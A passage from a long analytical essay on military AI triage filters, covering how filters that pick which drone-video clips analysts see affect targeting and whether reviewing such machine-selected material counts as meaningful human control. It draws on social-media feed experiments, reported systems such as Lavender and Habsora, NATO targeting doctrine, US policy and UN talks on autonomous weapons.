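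Bagchi and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter to *Science* that the comparison group in the first experiment did not have Meta's ordinary feed. Meta had made emergency changes around the election that reduced untrustworthy news, so the standard ranking looked better than it would have in a normal year. The experiments also changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else, including the politicians and publishers writing the posts, carried on as before.

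Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects on attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues ran one without the company's cooperation, described in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved them up or down as each of 1,256 participants used the site. After ten days, participants who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was small, but the experiment was also short. The results may differ from those of the Meta studies because those studies mostly changed the order of the feed or the sources in it, whereas this one targeted hostile posts.

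*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 that switched the platform's ranking on for some users and off for others. People who went from a chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on several questions, including policy priorities. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one produced no comparable change. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off.

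This asymmetry is the finding that should worry a military unit most. If the same happens with analysts, switching the filter off for a week won't reveal its effect on them, because they will keep looking for the objects and in the places they learned to expect while using it. Comparing them with people who had never used the filter would reveal more, but after a few years a unit may have no such people left.

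The Meta studies mostly measured the wrong thing for judging how triage affects analysts. Large changes in what people saw left their opinions almost untouched, but a voter's dislike of the other party has built up over years and from many sources, and three months of different posts may well do little to it. An analyst asked whether a launcher is parked behind a particular barn usually has no settled opinion and needs to see the barn to answer. The closest measure in the Meta studies is knowledge of the news, which fell when people saw less news but did not change in the chronological feed, so even this evidence is mixed.

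### An analyst's queue compared with a newspaper

Mr Gates read at least enough of each story he rejected to form a view. A detector computes a score for every clip, and "below the threshold" is about as informative as "no space". From either, an analyst learns only that other things ranked higher. Mr Gates spent roughly half a minute on each of his 1,333 reasons. At that speed, a person would need more than 800 hours to annotate the 99,740 clips that setting B discards, nearly a hundred times as long as the analysts spend watching the clips it passes.

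Software selection, however, can be repeated in a way that Mr Gates's could not. If the discarded clips are stored and the model is unchanged, an engineer can run the same 100,000 clips through the detector again with a lower threshold and list exactly what would have come through. Nobody could have had Mr Gates judge the eleven o'clock stories with the page still empty, as it was at half past seven. He also might have given a different answer, as he did with the three versions of Cardinal Stritch's complaint. For finding errors, this repeatability may be more useful than a written reason, particularly if reasons are as unreliable as White's explanation of the shortened columns.

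Switching newspapers gave a reader who distrusted Mr Gates only limited protection, because most American dailies took their national and foreign news from the same few agencies, and the Iowa papers reproduced the mix they were sent. Five newspapers that depend on one wire give a reader much less than five independent views, just as two detectors trained on similar video give a unit less than two independent checks. Readers could still compare the paper with what they learned from neighbours, letters, work and their own streets, but an analyst looking at a valley hundreds of miles away may have nothing to compare the feed with.

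McCombs and Shaw's argument about cause therefore applies more strongly to analysts than to voters. They argued that voters could not be forming their own view of the campaign because they had no way to follow it except through the media. If an analyst's picture of the valley matches the filter's output, the analyst is even less likely to have formed that picture independently, or to have shaped the output by showing an interest in certain things. The exception is a system that engineers retrain on what analysts accept, where the influence runs both ways and the filter and the analysts can end up confirming each other's choices.

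Historians of intelligence disagree about how much selection matters compared with collection. Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), argued that the United States had the relevant signals before the Japanese attack but lost them among irrelevant ones. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, later replied that no intercept had pointed to an attack on Pearl Harbor at all. Better triage might have helped if Wohlstetter is right, but not if Kahn is. The four earlier balloons could fit either account, because nobody has said publicly whether the speed gates removed their radar returns or the radars recorded none.

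An armed force could copy the feed experiments directly. Two teams would work from the same day's clips, one using setting A and the other setting B, and each would write an assessment of the enemy's numbers and habits. Comparing the assessments would be more useful than comparing the number of targets found, because it would show whether the team using B allowed for what it had not seen or concluded that the enemy was smaller and rarely used camouflage netting. The teams would have to swap settings from day to day so that a difference in their skill was not mistaken for an effect of the threshold.

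## Whether reviewing machine-selected material is meaningful human control

An analyst working at setting B can judge all 260 clips carefully and still give the commander a misleading picture of the enemy. Whether that analyst exercises meaningful human control depends on how the phrase is defined. Campaigners, philosophers and military researchers define it differently, and states have not agreed on a definition.

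### What the main accounts require of a reviewer

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). In a 2014 briefing paper, the group argued that law and practice already assume that people control when, where and how they use weapons, and what effects the weapons have. Someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not have that control.

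Jason DiNapoli, a US Army major and military lawyer, compares four definitions of meaningful human control that organisations published between 2014 and 2017, and argues for his own in *The End of the Loop* (2026). The last column below shows how each of the four applies to an analyst who sees only what a filter has passed.

| Organisation | Requirement that bears most on filtered material | Does the analyst meet it? |
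|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Full awareness of the target area, and the ability to react to any change there | No, because whatever the filter dropped is missing |
| Center for a New American Security | Enough information to ensure the action is lawful, given what the operator knows | Usually, because dropped items are not part of what the operator knows |
| Article 36 | Accurate information about the technology and the context of use | Only if someone tells the analyst what the filter tends to miss |
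| International Committee of the Red Cross | Sufficient understanding of the system, its surroundings and how they interact | Only on the same condition |

The robot arms committee's wording would disqualify nearly every commander in history, including those who had no software and whose analysts watched a twentieth of the video. The Center's wording is too lenient. It concerns only what the operator knows, so a filter can drop more material and leave the operator knowing less without breaching the requirement. The other two wordings are more useful here because information about the technology can include its miss rate. An analyst who knows that the detector finds 95 percent of lorries in the open but 18 percent of those under netting knows that the valley may contain lorries that appear in none of the clips.

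The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test with two conditions in 2018. Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. Under the tracing condition, its results must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

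On this account, the reviewer does not need to see the alternatives as long as the filter responds to whatever makes them important. The detector that scored a donkey cart as background fails the tracking condition because the commander cares about the rockets under the tarpaulin, and they do not change the score. Tracing is harder to judge because the analyst understands the war but does not know what the software drops, and the engineer may understand only the model.

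Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, spoke to more than fifty military practitioners about how armed forces choose targets. As Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes it, NATO's process has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives.
2. Staff develop and rank targets.
3. They match weapons to them.
4. The commander approves the list and assigns the targets to units.
5. Those units plan and carry out the missions.
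6. Staff assess the results.

Most of the choosing happens in the second phase of targeting, but the debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on the fifth, when somebody fires. One of her interviewees estimated that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. She concludes that software that determines what data people see may influence targeting as much as software that releases a weapon, and possibly more.

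People check each candidate several times in the second phase. They vet it (is the intelligence correct?), validate it (is it lawful, and does it serve the objectives?) and put it before a board that normally includes a legal adviser. Each check starts from a candidate that somebody has already found, so the reviewers, like a targeter working through Maven's list, can remove bad targets but can't add one that the filter dropped.

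An earlier step in the same phase, target system analysis, could provide a check on the filter. Staff study how an enemy system works as a whole, such as an air defence network and everything it depends on. If that study suggests that a regiment should have twelve launchers and the images show seven, staff have a reason to look for the other five. The work can take many months, and NATO has too few people to do much of it. Ekelhof expects militaries to automate it. If the software used the same sensors as the filter, its count of twelve would be a weaker check.

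Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems already in service and studied the failures of four that shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and were left with roles that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex". They argue that for control to be meaningful, an operator needs to understand the situation and how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. The operator should also be able to call off the attack.

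Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, ahead of control during research and development. This makes their account strict when applied to triage, because even a careful analyst can't scrutinise the choice to drop a clip without access to the dropped clips. However, air defence crews have seconds, while an analyst often has hours to open the raw video or ask another unit. Bode and Watts also warn that a reduced role for people comes to seem appropriate because many states have accepted it in practice. This is an interpretation and hard to test, but analysts who have only ever judged alerts may well regard that as the whole job.

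Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued for meaningful human certification rather than meaningful human control. Because people make poor decisions under pressure and with bad information, she would rather have them test a system before it is used, to establish that it does the task better than people do. The reviewer then doesn't need to see the material the system leaves out, provided that the testers did. The Spanish and Norwegian breast screening studies come close to this kind of testing, because researchers knew about many of the cancers in the scans that software set aside. Certification would give less assurance for a drone filter, since the enemy can change its camouflage the day after the test.

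### Options that never reach the commander

Talbert, the Army Reserve officer whose team searched the hotel cameras, distinguishes two errors a commander can make with software. In automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the system shows one "best" target and has already removed the others, so the commander can only decide whether to approve it. Rules on delegation don't help with the triage trap, because they specify who may decide on the assumption that this person can see the options.

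He gives the American Patriot missile crews of 2003 as a case of the first kind. They trusted the system's automated classification over human observations that correctly contradicted it, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Training in scepticism might have helped those crews, but it does not help a commander who is looking at a single highlighted building and has no other candidate to consider.

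Talbert's distinction is less sharp in practice than in his essay. An analyst could in principle see a lorry that the software leaves unmarked on a visible image, or an alert at the bottom of a list that nobody finishes, but in fact does not. Talbert allows for this when he writes that alternatives may be present "only nominally". The distinction works well for sorting the remedies, including his own.

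Where there are enough people, he wants the person who finds a target to be different from the person who authorises the strike, though this takes more staff and time. A small unit could use a short pause or a second check instead. He wants systems to hide their confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment, but only in some cases, because this slows the work. He also wants the decision-maker to state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now, though he admits that people under pressure may turn this into a ritual. He wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it, because if questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one, people will approve.

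All four apply to items already on the screen, so none would bring back a dropped one. Talbert recognises this and calls for a doctrine that applies earlier, requiring systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even when this is slower. He exempts defence against missiles and drone swarms, where people may have only seconds to respond.

How much the obligation would achieve depends on what counts as an alternative. If the software at setting B had to show one near miss for every clip it passed, analysts would watch another 260 clips, taking nearly nine hours, and find at least four more targets. This would be the same as lowering the threshold. Requiring alternatives of a different kind, such as by reserving part of the queue for lorries under netting, would do more. The software has no alternative to offer for an object that the model has no class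 for. The essay is one officer's argument and contains no measurements of how any of these safeguards perform.

### A score threshold as policy

The best-known example of a targeting threshold, and one of the most contested, comes from Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. According to his report, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak, and the number depended on the cut-off score officers chose. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man.

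The army denied this, saying that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If that is right, people judged each name individually, and no cut-off determined who was targeted. Checking either account would require the system's settings and logs, which the army hasn't published.

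If the officers' account is right, moving the cut-off changed who counted as a fighter. Commanders and lawyers should decide that, and they could hardly have done so by looking at names one at a time. The officers also said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred marked people and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked.

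An overall accuracy figure hides the effect of lowering the cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict cut-off marks 20,000 people as fighters and 95 percent of them are, which leaves 1,000 errors. A looser cut-off adds 17,000 people, of whom 84 percent are fighters, which adds 2,720 errors. Overall accuracy is about 90 percent, but about one in six of the added people is wrongly marked. A reviewer who has 20 seconds per name and doesn't know the cut-off can't tell which group a name came from.

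The sample also included only people the system had marked, so it measured precision. That was the more urgent figure for Lavender because a civilian marked by mistake may die, whereas a missed fighter is a problem for the army. For a drone filter that looks for missile launchers, missing one is the more serious error, so a single threshold policy would suit one of the two systems badly.

The army has been more open about another system, Habsora ("the Gospel" in English), which recommends targets to analysts. The army's website, as quoted by DiNapoli, describes the aim as a full match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by people. A high match rate is reassuring only if the analysts make their identifications independently. If they start from the recommendation, some of the agreement comes from the recommendation itself, and targets the system never recommended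 aren't counted.

### Misses that repeat

DiNapoli argues that people can have control without checking everything a machine has processed, just as a conductor does not have to play every instrument in the orchestra. This is the strongest point in favour of treating review as meaningful control, and the history of surveillance supports it. Analysts never saw most of the data, yet few people concluded that their commanders had lost control of the war. In the clip example, a commander who learns of 60 targets also has more to decide about than one who learns of only the five that unaided analysts would find.

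Ekelhof points out that NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Forces without prepared targets mostly react to whatever turns up, which gives a commander less control than a long list would. She thinks software may increase people's control by helping them understand the battlefield better.

The comparison with a conductor fails in one respect. A conductor has the score and will hear that the violins have not come in, but an analyst has no list of the lorries that ought to be in the valley and so may not notice when the algorithm leaves some out.

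The errors of a filter also differ in kind from those of a tired or overstretched person, because they repeat. Suppose that a lorry stands under netting in the same yard for a month and appears in one clip a day. Analysts who watch a random 5 percent of the clips will probably miss it on any given day, but the chance that they miss it thirty days running is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 21\%.$$

The filter at setting B passes about 18 percent of netted lorries. If the yard looks much the same every day, the scores will barely change, and the other 82 percent will stay hidden all month. The filter has a better chance than the random watchers of finding the lorry for the first three days, but a worse chance from the fourth day on.

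This comparison favors the random watchers, who spend 167 hours a day against the filtered unit's nine. If the filtered unit kept all those hours, it could watch the top 5,000 clips, which include everything that setting A passes, and find at least 35 of the 45 netted lorries. So part of the harm comes from cutting viewing hours when the software is introduced. Changes in light and camera angle would also give a real detector more than one chance to spot a lorry.

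Everyone who uses the same software shares its blind spots. If ten units use one detector and it misses a lorry, all ten may report an empty yard, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Units that searched in different ways would probably find the lorry between them. More than 100,000 people use Maven, so a gap in one model could affect many decisions at once.

People also miss things systematically. Analysts return to the roads where they found something before, and NORAD's operators all worked behind the same speed gates long before anyone used machine learning. But ten analysts with different habits disagree, and a commander can notice the disagreement.

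A reviewer who has time, evidence and the authority to refuse controls whether the force strikes a target on the screen, but not which targets appear there. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two decisions as one.

### Whether control moves to the people who build the filter

DiNapoli's own definition is looser than the four above. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this when they design and test a system, operate it, or oversee it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another.

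The operator of a triage filter can't make up for weak testing, because the operator doesn't see what the testing failed to find. Oversight has a similar limit. DiNapoli gives the example of a person supervising a swarm of drones, who can't follow each one but corrects the swarm when it does something unexpected. He compares her to someone microwaving popcorn, who can't control each kernel but can stop the machine when the popcorn starts to burn. A filter's misses produce no such warning, so overseers can correct them only if they look for them, for instance by sampling the discarded material.

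The people who choose the labels may have more influence than they realise. Ekelhof asks what labels militaries will apply and gives "combatant" and "hostile intent" among her examples, both of which call for a legal judgment. A contractor who marks men in training video as combatants makes that judgment thousands of times, from their appearance, before a military lawyer sees any target. People also decide which terrain the model is trained on when they pick the footage, and how much material analysts never see when they set the threshold.

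A commander could keep hold of the threshold if staff expressed it in terms a commander uses. Let $p$ be the chance that a clip holds a target, $c$ the cost of watching the clip and $v$ the cost of missing the target, measured in the same unit. The clip is worth showing when

$$p \ge \frac{c}{v}.$$

Suppose a clip takes two minutes to watch. If the commander would give an hour of analysts' time to find one more lorry, the software should show clips with at least a 1 in 30 chance of holding one. If a mobile missile launcher is worth 100 hours, the threshold falls to 1 in 3,000. In the clip example, the footage between the two settings holds one target in every 61 clips, so this commander would choose setting B for lorries and setting A for launchers. Footage below setting A holds only one target in about 9,800 clips, which is too few on average even for launchers.

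The commander decides how important a launcher is, and engineers turn that judgment into a score. The method requires detector scores that behave like real probabilities, which detectors often fail to produce for unfamiliar objects. It also can't assign a value to something nobody has thought of.

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose giving commanders a related control. A program would combine the detector's confidence with the commander's tolerance for risk to determine which detections a person must inspect. A commander in a hurry could let high-confidence detections skip inspection, and a person would still authorise every strike.

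That setting governs what happens to detections. Lowrance and colleagues consider missed targets the worse error, and write that the only remedy is for analysts to spot-check sensor data without cues from the software. They don't say how much data analysts should check, or who would free them to do it during a battle with thousands of targets a day. A commander given only their risk setting would control how carefully people check alerts, but not how many targets the software misses.

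### Who answers for a miss

Past accidents suggest that operators take the blame even when designers share the fault. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. According to a report DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or installing the technology had faced any known consequences. He borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

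DiNapoli wants responsibility to follow control. In his example, a commander sends a drone to strike a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with the people who built and tested it. But Ekelhof warns that responsibility may shift towards superiors or developers, or disappear, if armed forces don't consider the software's effects before they introduce it.

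Neither example covers a person the software never showed. The drone could find the right man while the screen fails to mark the child standing beside him. The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including verifying the target as far as feasible. Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The word is deliberately vague; DiNapoli quotes the law professor Charlie Trumbull as noting that such terms leave states some discretion until practice clarifies them.

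Armed forces have no comparable duty to find every enemy launcher. A commander who misses one answers to superiors and to the soldiers it fires on. Staff can also catch a miss at the site of a proposed strike more easily than a missed launcher. They know where the strike will land, so an analyst can open the raw video of that place, but they don't know where to look for a missed launcher.

Suppose that staff propose 1,000 strikes, that civilians are close to the target in 100 of them, and that the software fails to mark anyone in 30 of those. Reviewers who rely on the marks will approve 30 strikes wrongly believing that nobody is nearby. If each site has 20 clips, watching all of them takes 40 minutes. That is too long when a vehicle is about to drive away, but hardly so for a building that staff have studied for days. For the building, "the software showed nobody" is a poor defence because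 reviewers had time to watch the clips. The defence is stronger in a fast strike, where the question of responsibility shifts to whoever chose the threshold for detecting people.

Raising the score needed to mark a shape as a person leaves more civilians off the screen, and it makes the display look tidier. Lavender's reported cut-off works in the opposite direction, because raising the score needed to mark someone as a fighter protects civilians. A programme that tunes both thresholds by counting false alarms will set the one for detecting people too high.

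Earlier experience with drones gives some reason to examine the whole targeting process rather than the weapon alone. Ekelhof cites a study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, which found that neglecting the parts of that process other than the aircraft had increased the risk to civilians.

A commander can fairly be held responsible for a filter's miss rate if staff have explained it to them. If nobody measured the rate, the people who put the filter into service are more responsible than the analyst who trusted it.

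### What the rules cover

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive also covers weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, and DiNapoli argues that this leaves out software that finds and proposes targets unless it is part of a weapon.

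In 2020 the Army tested three systems that together cover most of the steps between collecting sensor data and firing a weapon. One gathered and enriched data from many sensors, another recognised threats and generated coordinates, and the third paired targets with weapons. Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive doesn't govern them.

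Legal reviews may miss such software too. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The United States hasn't joined the protocol. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy but doesn't accept a duty to review new means and methods.

Some rules do apply to decision aids. The department's ethical principles for AI call for staff to understand the technology and for its methods and data sources to be auditable, and its general testing policy applies to systems it acquires. Neither the principles nor the directive, as DiNapoli describes them, sets a miss rate or requires anyone to measure one. He wants a single standard of meaningful human control from target development through the attack, although the United States has repeatedly rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks.

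A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so it covers the supply of information as well as the launch. But someone who reads filtered warnings would still be in the loop, so even this rule doesn't settle how much the person has to see.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those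 opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate such a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

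News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as those that select and engage targets "without human intervention in those functions". If the instrument keeps that scope, it will not cover a system that picks 260 clips out of 100,000 and leaves a person to approve each target, however little the person sees. The experts could widen the scope before 2028. But any party can block the result, and governments that resisted binding rules for weapons have even less reason to accept them for software that leaves the final decision to a person.
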